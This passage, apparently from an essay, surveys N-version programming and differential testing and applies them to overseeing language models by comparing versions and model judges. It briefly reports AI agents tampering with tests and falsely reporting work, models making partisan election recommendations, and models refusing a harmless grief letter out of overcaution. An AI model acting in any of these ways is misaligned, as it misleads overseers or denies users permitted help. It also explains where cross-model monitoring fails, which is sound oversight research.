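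Their opening example is a function that prints part of a block of memory, given a starting position and a length. The programmer knew that the sum of the two numbers could exceed the largest integer the computer can store, and that it would then usually wrap round to a negative number. So the function stops if the sum is smaller than the starting position. But the C standard leaves such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that assumption the sum can never be smaller than the starting position, and Clang deletes the check when optimizing. If the starting position is 100 below the largest integer and the length is 101, the unoptimized program stops safely, but the optimized program prints memory it should not access. Both compilations are correct under the standard, and the bug is in the source code.

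In another case, both outputs were wrong. The network tool tcpdump prints a message containing two addresses, and it prepared both in the same small area of memory, so whichever it prepared last overwrote the other. C does not specify which is prepared first. The message showed the second address twice when Clang compiled the tool, and the first address twice when GCC did. The mistake was in tcpdump, so a tester would have been wrong to blame either compiler. After the report, tcpdump's developers found seven more places with what seemed to be the same mistake.

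Li and Su compiled 23 open-source projects with GCC and Clang, at five optimization levels each, and ran them on automatically generated inputs. They reported 78 bugs, of which developers confirmed 65 and fixed 52. Only three were miscompilations, and four came from differences in how the compilers handle fractions. Six arose because the C standard permits more than one line number for a statement that spans several lines, so programs that print line numbers gave different output. Most of the rest were mistakes in the programs, such as reading a variable before giving it a value.

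The method works only if a program gives the same output every time it runs. One of the tested programs, Wireshark, puts the time of day in its warnings, so the researchers had to remove these timestamps before comparing outputs. For a language model, differences caused by sampling and style would also have to be removed, and no simple filter can do that.

Yang and colleagues could blame the compilers for disagreements because their test programs were valid. Li and Su trusted the compilers, so they could blame the programs. Someone comparing language models often can't be sure of either the instructions or the models. The request may be ambiguous, or the developer's principles may conflict, in which case a difference between two models may be better evidence of a problem in the instructions than of a fault in either model.

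### Disagreement as a test of the specification

Zhang and colleagues used this idea to look for faults in specifications. They began with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests for which no response could fully serve both values. They also generated variants in which the user leaned towards one value. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, and they kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently distinct.

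All 12 models responded to the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then matched each model's response to a point on the scale. It did this for both values. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' points, taking whichever value gives the larger figure:

D = max (SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

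If five models score 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 on a value, the standard deviation is 1.8. If they score 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, it is 0.6. The researchers set the cut-off for high disagreement at 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart.

In more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models differed significantly, and more than 70,000 showed strong divergence across most of the models. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke disagreement, much as a tester might pick requests near a refusal threshold, so these figures do not describe everyday use.

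The researchers then checked whether disagreement predicted violations of a specification. They tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which they describe as the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and rated each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers flagged a response if a majority of judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

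| Scenarios | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The share of scenarios in which all five OpenAI models were flagged rose from 0.7% where the models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

Some rise in the first column of figures is expected, since a wider spread of responses is more likely to include a bad one. The rise in the second column is more surprising, because a wider spread should also be more likely to include a good one. Zhang and colleagues infer that when five varied responses all fail, the specification is often at fault. They found scenarios in which two of its principles conflicted. One requires a model to assume that users have good intentions, and others restrict risky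 information. If a request has both a dangerous use and a legitimate research use, the model can violate the restrictions by answering or the assumption of good intentions by refusing.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. A difficult scenario could make models both disagree and fail, regardless of the specification. The researchers acknowledge that pretraining data and alignment methods probably contributed to the differences, and that they relied mainly on Claude models to score disagreement. Even in the group with the most disagreement, all five models failed together in fewer than one in ten scenarios.

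The table also roughly tests the premise that a difference means a fault. The five models shared a developer and a written specification. In 17.9% of the scenarios where they strongly disagreed, the judges found nothing wrong with any of the responses. In the other 82.1%, the judges flagged at least one response, but not all of these are cases of misalignment, since a flag could mean only that compliance was unclear.

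The judges often disagreed with one another too. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed least, and they would have agreed on about half the responses if each had flagged at random at its own rate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Flagging a response whenever at least one judge objected raised the share of highest-disagreement scenarios in which all five models failed from 9.7% to 49.4%.

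Many of these disputes were about what the specification meant. One parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The judge o3 found the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases themselves and concluded that most came from different readings of the principles, and few from carelessness. An overseer who sends a disputed response to a model judge may get another disagreement.

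### Behaviour with a narrow enough standard

A difference between versions is most clearly a fault when nearly every developer and user would object to the same act and a record shows whether it happened. Tampering with tests usually meets both conditions, but the task must still make clear whether the agent may change the tests. If the user wanted them updated because the program's intended behaviour had changed, an agent that left them alone would be at fault.

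False reports of completed work also qualify. If two agents both report that they ran the tests and only one log contains a test run, the other report is false. A reviewer still has to find out why, because a model might have misread an error message or confused two commands. Such mistakes are a less likely explanation if the agent repeatedly reports work that its log does not contain.

Some rules about what models say to users are nearly as clear. Zhang and colleagues looked for outlier responses, which differed by at least four points from those of at least nine of the other 11 models. When an undecided voter asked whom to choose for president, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. The researchers call this clear misalignment and expect every developer's specification to require political neutrality. In such cases, models from different developers could be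 used to check one another.

The same search picked out three Claude models that declined to write a letter in the voice of a user's dead father. The refusals were sympathetic, and the stated reason was that such a letter might blur important boundaries during the user's grief. Zhang and colleagues consider this too cautious. Many people would agree, but a developer could reasonably defend either response, even though most other models wrote the letter. The same is true of most differences in tone and in how models weigh contested values. Borderline refusals are harder to classify, because developers who agree that a model should not help with serious harm may still disagree about which requests it should refuse. A comparison can find all these differences, but reviewing them takes time, and somebody has to decide what the developer wanted before calling either version faulty.

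## Do separately written programs fail separately?

Compiler testers can usually compare several compilers that already exist. In N-version programming, an organisation commissions several versions of the same program from teams that don't discuss the work with each other. If one team makes a mistake, the other teams' programs should outvote the faulty one.

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1977 and 1978, taking the idea from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a critical component and follow the majority. Copies of a component tend to wear out at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so Chen and Avizienis wanted separate teams to write the programs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, finds two assumptions behind this. One is that separate teams will mostly make different mistakes, so their programs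 will rarely fail together. A much stronger one is that the programs fail independently, so learning that one failed on an input doesn't change the chance that another did too.

Majority voting would be very effective if separately written programs failed independently. If each of three programs fails on an input with probability p, at least two of them fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, work through an example in which p is one in a million. The vote then fails on about three inputs in a trillion, and a system that runs once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testing can't establish the actual chance for the most critical systems. If a system fails on one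 ten-hour flight in a billion, a tester with one copy would have to run it for more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that supporters of the method also hoped to save money. If two programs rarely shared a mistake, testers could run both on huge numbers of inputs and accept every output on which the programs agreed, without working out the right answers. Each program could also be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be. Somebody suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

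### Stopping when two programs disagree

Some systems use two programs and take no vote. Knight and Leveson describe one that controls the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Its two programs run on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compares their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects, and the crew can fly and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals and points around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

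These systems have a safe state to fall back on, so they don't need to identify which program is wrong. Bishop calculates the benefit by supposing that half of all the programs teams might write for a job are free of faults. Three programs chosen at random would then include a faultless majority 50% of the time, but a random pair would include at least one faultless program 75% of the time. If one program in the pair is faultless, any error by the other produces a disagreement and the system stops safely. The drawbacks are that the system stops even when only one program errs, and that it carries on if both make the same error.

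### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Two earlier experiments could not have answered this, because the researchers had assumed that an output was correct whenever both programs produced it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson explain that they tested statistical independence because it has an exact definition and some engineers already relied on it. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" for the method was that separate work would give a "low probability" of similar errors, but he never said how low.

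They chose a simplified anti-missile problem from an aerospace company. A program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines them using rules supplied with the input. It reports 241 true-or-false results, including the launch decision.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote the program in Pascal. They were graduate students or advanced undergraduates, and their instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. An earlier trial had exposed ambiguities in the specification. Rounding differences had also made some programs in that trial appear to fail, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision.

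Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right outputs. A finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of tests for each program, because using the same set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and checked the results against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such events corresponded to about 20 years of use.

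The programs were very reliable. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1%.

Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. If program i fails on an input with probability pᵢ, and the failures are independent, then:

- The probability that no program fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).
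- The probability that exactly one fails is P₁, the sum over all the programs of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ).
- The probability that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

They estimated each pᵢ from the program's own failures. They then compared K, the number of inputs on which two or more programs really failed, with the number expected from n inputs:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The z statistic is the gap, in standard deviations, between K, the observed number of shared failures, and the number expected if the programs failed independently. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. K was 1,255 and z was 100.51. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127, about a tenth of the observed number.

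The difference is even larger for bigger groups. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same inputs.

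Knight and Leveson concluded that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, so reliability estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works, and they asked for experiments on other problems.

### Shared mistakes and shared difficulties

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs. Some were ordinary slips by one person. In one program, a function call contained `y[i]` where it needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these were generally harder to spot.

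Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, as the specification required. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. For example, the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians both round to 1.00000 at five decimal places. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

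Another shared mistake caused failures that overlapped much more. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these values. Because the rest of their programs differed, the mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program also failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

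Programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different logical errors that produced correlated failures. They attributed this to some inputs being special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. Knight and Leveson write in their reply that these failures puzzled them at first because some of the faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. According to Brilliant and colleagues, giving the teams slightly different working conditions would probably not prevent such failures.

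Bishop describes another mechanism, error masking, which may have made the launch interceptor problem unusually prone to joint failures. Suppose a condition is true if at least one group of points has some property. If one group clearly has it, a program that misjudges another group still gives the right result. The misjudgement affects the result only when no other group has the property. That depends on the input, so the same inputs can expose errors in all the programs, and their failures cluster on those inputs even if their internal errors are unrelated. Bishop says masking could raise the rate of joint failure on this problem by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that the problem may be close to a worst case in this respect.

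Error masking limits how far the tenfold excess applies to other programs, but it doesn't explain the shared misunderstandings of geometry, which are easier to imagine in other software. Yang and colleagues found that unrelated compilers did not share wrong outputs, but those compilers had optimizers with very different internal designs, while the students had all solved the same geometric problems.

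### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Avizienis wrote that its figures measured "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one.

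They pointed out that Avizienis's group had also used students. In their own experiment, one participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program had failures that correlated with those of a program by a student with no professional experience. They had also followed the published description of N-version programming, which specified independently written programs, and had isolated the programmers in the same way as the critics had.

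Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said the students had already tested their programs and the 200 tests only confirmed that the programs were good enough to study. They also questioned whether more testing would remove shared faults in particular, since the people who design tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers. A German experiment covered in Bishop's review offers some support for this. Mistakes in the specification caused 12 of all 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

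The critics also considered the problem too small to allow much diversity. Its specification had six pages, while the one for a later flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document had dictated algorithms and intermediate results, so the teams had less freedom to differ. They quoted the UCLA report's conclusion that part of the program had been "overspecified".

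The UCLA researchers said they had obtained a different result, because only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson answered that this was the wrong thing to count. Different faults can fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test independence. The reply set out what each experiment had measured:

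| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Failure rate of one program | Failure rate of three programs voting | Failures independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
| Chen | 7 | 32 | Not reported | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| UCLA flight control | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |

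Where figures existed, Knight and Leveson's programs were much more reliable than the critics' own, although Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. The table also shows that voting cut the failure rate in their experiment by a factor of about 17. But three independent programs that each failed at a rate of 0.0007 would have had a combined failure rate of about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, roughly 27 times lower than the measured rate.

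Another of Joseph's objections matters more for comparing versions than it did for voting. He argued that a system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs make similar errors at the same time, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted every joint failure. They replied that a voter left without a majority has also failed, because it produces no output. But if versions are compared only to detect faults, a fault stays hidden only when they agree on a wrong result. The distinction seems to have made little difference in this experiment. When the researchers repeated the voting for each of the 241 results separately, the outcome was the same. Each result is either true or false, so two programs that both get it wrong necessarily agree.

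The critics were right that nobody had shown how much a better process could help. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment in which the teams followed Lyu's stricter rules and passed much more extensive acceptance tests. The remaining programs had far fewer faults per line of code than Knight and Leveson's, and no identical or very similar fault appeared in more than two of them. After the first round of acceptance tests, an average group of three programs was about 13 times as reliable as a single program.

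### NASA's twenty programs and a repeat in Hong Kong

NASA's experiment began in 1985 and involved people from both sides of the dispute. Knight and Kelly are both co-authors of the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Sixty programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program for aircraft and spacecraft navigation. The program must work out which of its eight sensors have failed, then estimate acceleration from the rest.

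*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that the programs had to pass 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 further tests before running on 920,746 inputs. Seven programs never failed, but two to eight of the others failed together on some inputs. Another analysis of the programs, *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, found that both related and unrelated errors could cause joint failures. Bishop gives an example in which two programs had different faults in the part that detects broken sensors, and both tended to fail when a sensor's status changed.

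Estimates of how much voting helped NASA's programs vary widely. The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a thirtyfold reduction in failures, Bishop reports that an average group of three failed a quarter as often as a single program, and Cai and colleagues estimate an improvement of 80 to 330 times. Part of the gap arises because Cai and colleagues start from a failure rate of 0.069 for a single program, although their own count of almost 100,000 failures across 20 programs and 920,746 inputs gives about 0.005. Averages also hide how much the benefit depended on which programs were grouped together. Bishop says that most groups of three masked every failure, while a tenth of the groups cut failures by 20% or less.

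Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2002 with 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who wrote the program from a corrected specification. The teams repeated some of the earlier mistakes. Four forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits, as 11 NASA teams had done 17 years earlier in another programming language. One kind of display error appeared in 13 of the 34 programs. About 1,200 acceptance tests revealed such faults, and afterwards 30 of the programs ran on 100,000 random inputs without a failure.

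The other four failed on between 2 and 2,760 inputs each, and there were 57 inputs on which two of them failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, about 63 joint failures would be expected, so there was no overall excess. All 57 involved one poorly written program, whose team had hard-coded a result for a particular test. Four failing programs are too few to establish independence, and the match may be partly luck, because one pair failed together 25 times when about 8 would be expected, and another pair never failed together when about 17 would be expected.

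Even so, this is the best evidence here for Avizienis's side. A clean specification and thorough testing removed many shared faults, though Knight and Leveson had doubted that testing would. But those tests required the right answers to some 1,200 cases. An overseer who compares model versions because nobody knows the right answers can't remove shared faults that way.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

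In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the launch interceptor specification to five AI agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Together, the systems ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models. Each combination of system and model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification, 15 examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no advice on algorithms.

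Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 programs then ran on one million inputs, and a newly written reference program supplied the right answers. Twenty-seven never failed, including all 11 from Codex. Most of the rest failed on a few hundred inputs, but one failed on 10,469.

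Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.20). The failures overlapped at least as much as in 1986, but the excess is smaller because the measure counts an input once whether two programs failed on it or twenty, and because the one very bad program raised the number expected by chance.

There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so their error correlation ρ was 1. In 50 others, ρ was zero or negative. The published counts of matching pairs are possible only if 16 of the 21 programs that failed (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) all failed on exactly the same inputs. Someone who compared two of these 16 programs would probably have seen no difference on any of the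 million inputs, even if the two were written in different languages and came from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

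The paper attributes most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions seem more hard than ambiguous, since the circumcircle is the wrong circle to use. The paper's account of two other conditions fits ambiguity better. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an angle with a number slightly above 180 degrees, while the reference program compared the complementary angle with a number slightly below it. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave different results with the limited-precision function. This is the consistent comparison problem again, and the same outputs might have counted as correct against another reference program.

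Ron and colleagues also tested voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not correct the most common mistake when two of the three programs shared it. About a quarter of the groups contained at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures, and each of these groups failed on every input where those programs did.

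The experiment covers one small problem, and each configuration wrote one program. The authors acknowledge both limits and expect that another run would change the exact counts. With only one program per configuration, they can't separate differences between models from variation between attempts by the same model. They list shared training data as a possible confounder but don't discuss whether the models had already seen this problem. The models probably had, because Knight and Leveson published the specification in 1986 and researchers have discussed it ever since. If the training data included solutions, the models may have reproduced the same correct methods and the same mistakes, and their failures on an unfamiliar problem might overlap less.

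## Why separate development does not give independent failures

Two programmers who never meet can still find the same inputs difficult. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that this alone makes separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Some inputs are harder than others

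Teams given the same specification could write many different programs. Let θ(x) be the share of all these possible programs that fail on input x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on x. The expected failure rate of such a program, E[θ], is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in use.

Now the company picks another team at random. On a given input, each program fails with probability θ(x), and the two choices are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

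P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]² alone. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of them defeats half of all programs. Every other input defeats one program in a thousand.

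- The expected failure rate of one program is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%.
- Independent programs would both fail on 0.00599² = 0.000036 of inputs.
- These programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0025 of inputs, about 70 times as many.

The teams did not influence each other, but if one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 0.6% to 42%. Adding a third program only halves the rate at which all the programs fail together, from about one input in 400 to one in 800. An independent third program would have cut that rate by a factor of 167.

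Low failure rates do not make failures independent. If θ were 0.4 on every input, programs would fail often, but independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case they considered realistic, in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs, but two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An engineer would need 17 versions to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but would calculate that five were enough if they assumed independence.

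The error masking Bishop describes is a special case. If internal mistakes can affect the result only on a share P₀ of inputs, θ has a fixed value on those inputs and is zero on the rest, so two programs fail together 1/P₀ times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If P₀ is 1%, the factor is 100, however common the internal mistakes are. Bishop uses this to explain why some unrelated faults in nuclear reactor shutdown software had almost the same degree of dependence.

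### What a different method has to change

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from one population, so an input is equally hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different development methods. If θA(x) is the chance that a program made by method A fails on x, and θB(x) is the same for method B, then:

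P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose that in the earlier example each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap. Both programs then fail together on about 0.000011 of inputs, less than a third of the independent rate. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the rate is 0.00126, or 35 times the independent rate. Chance alone would make the methods share one in a hundred of their hard inputs, and the covariance is negative only if they share fewer than that.

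In an experiment that Bishop describes, researchers switched faults on and off in the reactor programs and measured how often each pair caused a joint failure. Some pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. The strongest negative dependence was between faults with opposite biases. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0, so the two programs were never wrong at once. Similarly, if one model judge errs only by approving bad answers and another errs only by rejecting good ones, every error produces a disagreement.

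It is harder to arrange this for a whole program or model. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says the covariance is probably not negative, but that even then Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. A second method can therefore still help, but a company that buys a checking model from a different developer cannot be sure that different inputs will be hard for it. Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a sequence of decisions and show that different decisions probably lead to different behaviour. For a language model, those decisions would include the choice of training text and rewards. If two developers train on the same public text, and that text repeats a false claim about a medicine, both models may repeat the claim even if the developers' other decisions differed.

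Both models of joint failure also assume that the teams work separately. But a fine-tune can inherit its base model's mistakes. If further training neither fixes these mistakes nor adds new ones, the fine-tune and its base fail on the same inputs. In the example above, both would fail on 0.6% of inputs, compared with 0.25% for two separately developed versions. Checkpoints and fine-tunes can therefore fail together more often than Eckhardt and Lee's result predicts.

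### How much one pair can catch

These results are averages over the pairs a company might have drawn, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs whose failures never overlap could come from a population in which failures are independent, just as a fair coin can land heads twice in a row. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say the reliability of a particular diverse system remains difficult to evaluate.

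If somebody has tested both versions on questions with known answers, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose two models judge claims that are all false, and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which both accept the same false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the covariance of the two models' errors. The error rates also limit the overlap, whatever the correlation:

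max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of cases that both models get wrong cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. It must be above zero only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if one model accepts 70% of a set of false claims and the other accepts 60%, at least 30% of the claims must be accepted by both.

Coverage is the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes, and it equals 1 − (false agreement)/min(p₁, p₂). The table applies this formula to 1,000 false claims, of which one model accepts 100 and the other 50. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, the first for language models from different families and the second for models from the same family.

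| Error correlation ρ | False claims both models accept | Errors of the better model exposed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (the lowest possible) | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 28 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 21 | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The correlation cannot reach 1 here because one model makes twice as many errors as the other. Its maximum is 0.69, which occurs when the less accurate model makes every error that the more accurate one makes, so a correlation of 0.36 is more than half the maximum.

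A partner with a lower correlation is not always better. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse checker may also be less accurate. Suppose the model with the 5% error rate had a partner that accepts 20% of false claims instead of 10%, with a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36. Both models would then accept 33 of the 1,000 false claims instead of 29, and coverage would fall from 43% to 35%.

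Making both models more accurate does not solve the problem either. If they have the same error rate p, the formula for coverage reduces to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). At a correlation ρ of 0.36, cutting p from 5% to 1% raises coverage only from 61% to 63%. The models make fewer errors, but comparing them still misses more than a third of the errors that remain.

An overseer cannot calculate p₁, p₂ or ρ from agreement alone, because that requires knowing which claims are false. The overseer can measure them on questions with known answers, but must then assume that the results apply to questions without known answers.

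### Failing together and failing identically

The formula for false agreement covers yes-or-no judgements, where two wrong answers are always the same. If two versions can be wrong in different ways, comparing them may expose an error even when both fail. *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability* (McAllister, Tai and Vouk, 1987), written for NASA, models this. In its simplest model, a program has r possible outputs, one of them right, and a failing program is equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones. Two failing programs then produce the same wrong output with probability 1/(r − 1). That is 100% for a yes-or-no question, 33% for a multiple-choice question with four options, and 1% for a question with 101 possible outputs.

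Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the possible wrong outputs, and one common mistake can remove most of the advantage of having many. McAllister and colleagues simulated programs with ten possible wrong outputs, one of which accounted for 99.91% of failures. When two such programs both failed, their outputs would match about 99.8% of the time. Voting among five of them was no more reliable than if each program could only answer yes or no.

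The report also includes measurements of identical failures in early versions of the inertial-navigation programs from NASA's experiment, before most of the faults had been fixed. The researchers ran four sets of programs on 200 random tests and compared up to 52 output values for each pair. They counted values within 0.0001 of each other as equal.

| Programs in the set | Average failure rate of one program | Share of joint failures with the same wrong output | Tests on which an average pair failed identically |
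|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 65% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 37.9% | 21% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 36.6% | 32% | 5.4% |
| 13 | 44.3% | 36% | 9.2% |

Even with 52 values to compare, programs that failed together often gave the same wrong output. The programs in the set of four were the most reliable, but they shared more of their mistakes than those in the set of six, which failed twice as often. As a result, comparing outputs missed more joint failures for an average pair from the set of four than for an average pair from the set of six.

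The tolerance also hid failures where one program's number was just close enough to the right answer to pass and the other's was just too far away, but the two were close enough to match each other. With these cases included, an average pair from the set of four hid a failure on 16.6% of tests, only slightly below the 18.5% failure rate of a single program.

For language models, this is a reason to compare detailed outputs. Suppose two models review a loan agreement, and both overlook a clause that lets the lender raise the interest rate. Asked whether the lender can raise the rate, both answer no, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake. If they also have to name the clause that fixes the rate, one may name clause 7 and the other clause 12, which would prompt somebody to read the agreement. But detailed outputs also differ for many harmless reasons, so somebody has to review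 more false alarms.

### What repeated comparison can find

Coverage describes how many errors a comparison exposes, but a tester who repairs faults needs to see each fault only once. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports work with Susan Brilliant on how much longer it takes to find a fault without an oracle. They define a fault's overlap ratio, r, as the share of its failures on which the comparison program produces the same wrong output. A tester with an oracle needs an average of 1/p random tests to find a fault that causes a failure with probability p. A tester who only compares two programs needs an average of at most 1/((1 − r)p).

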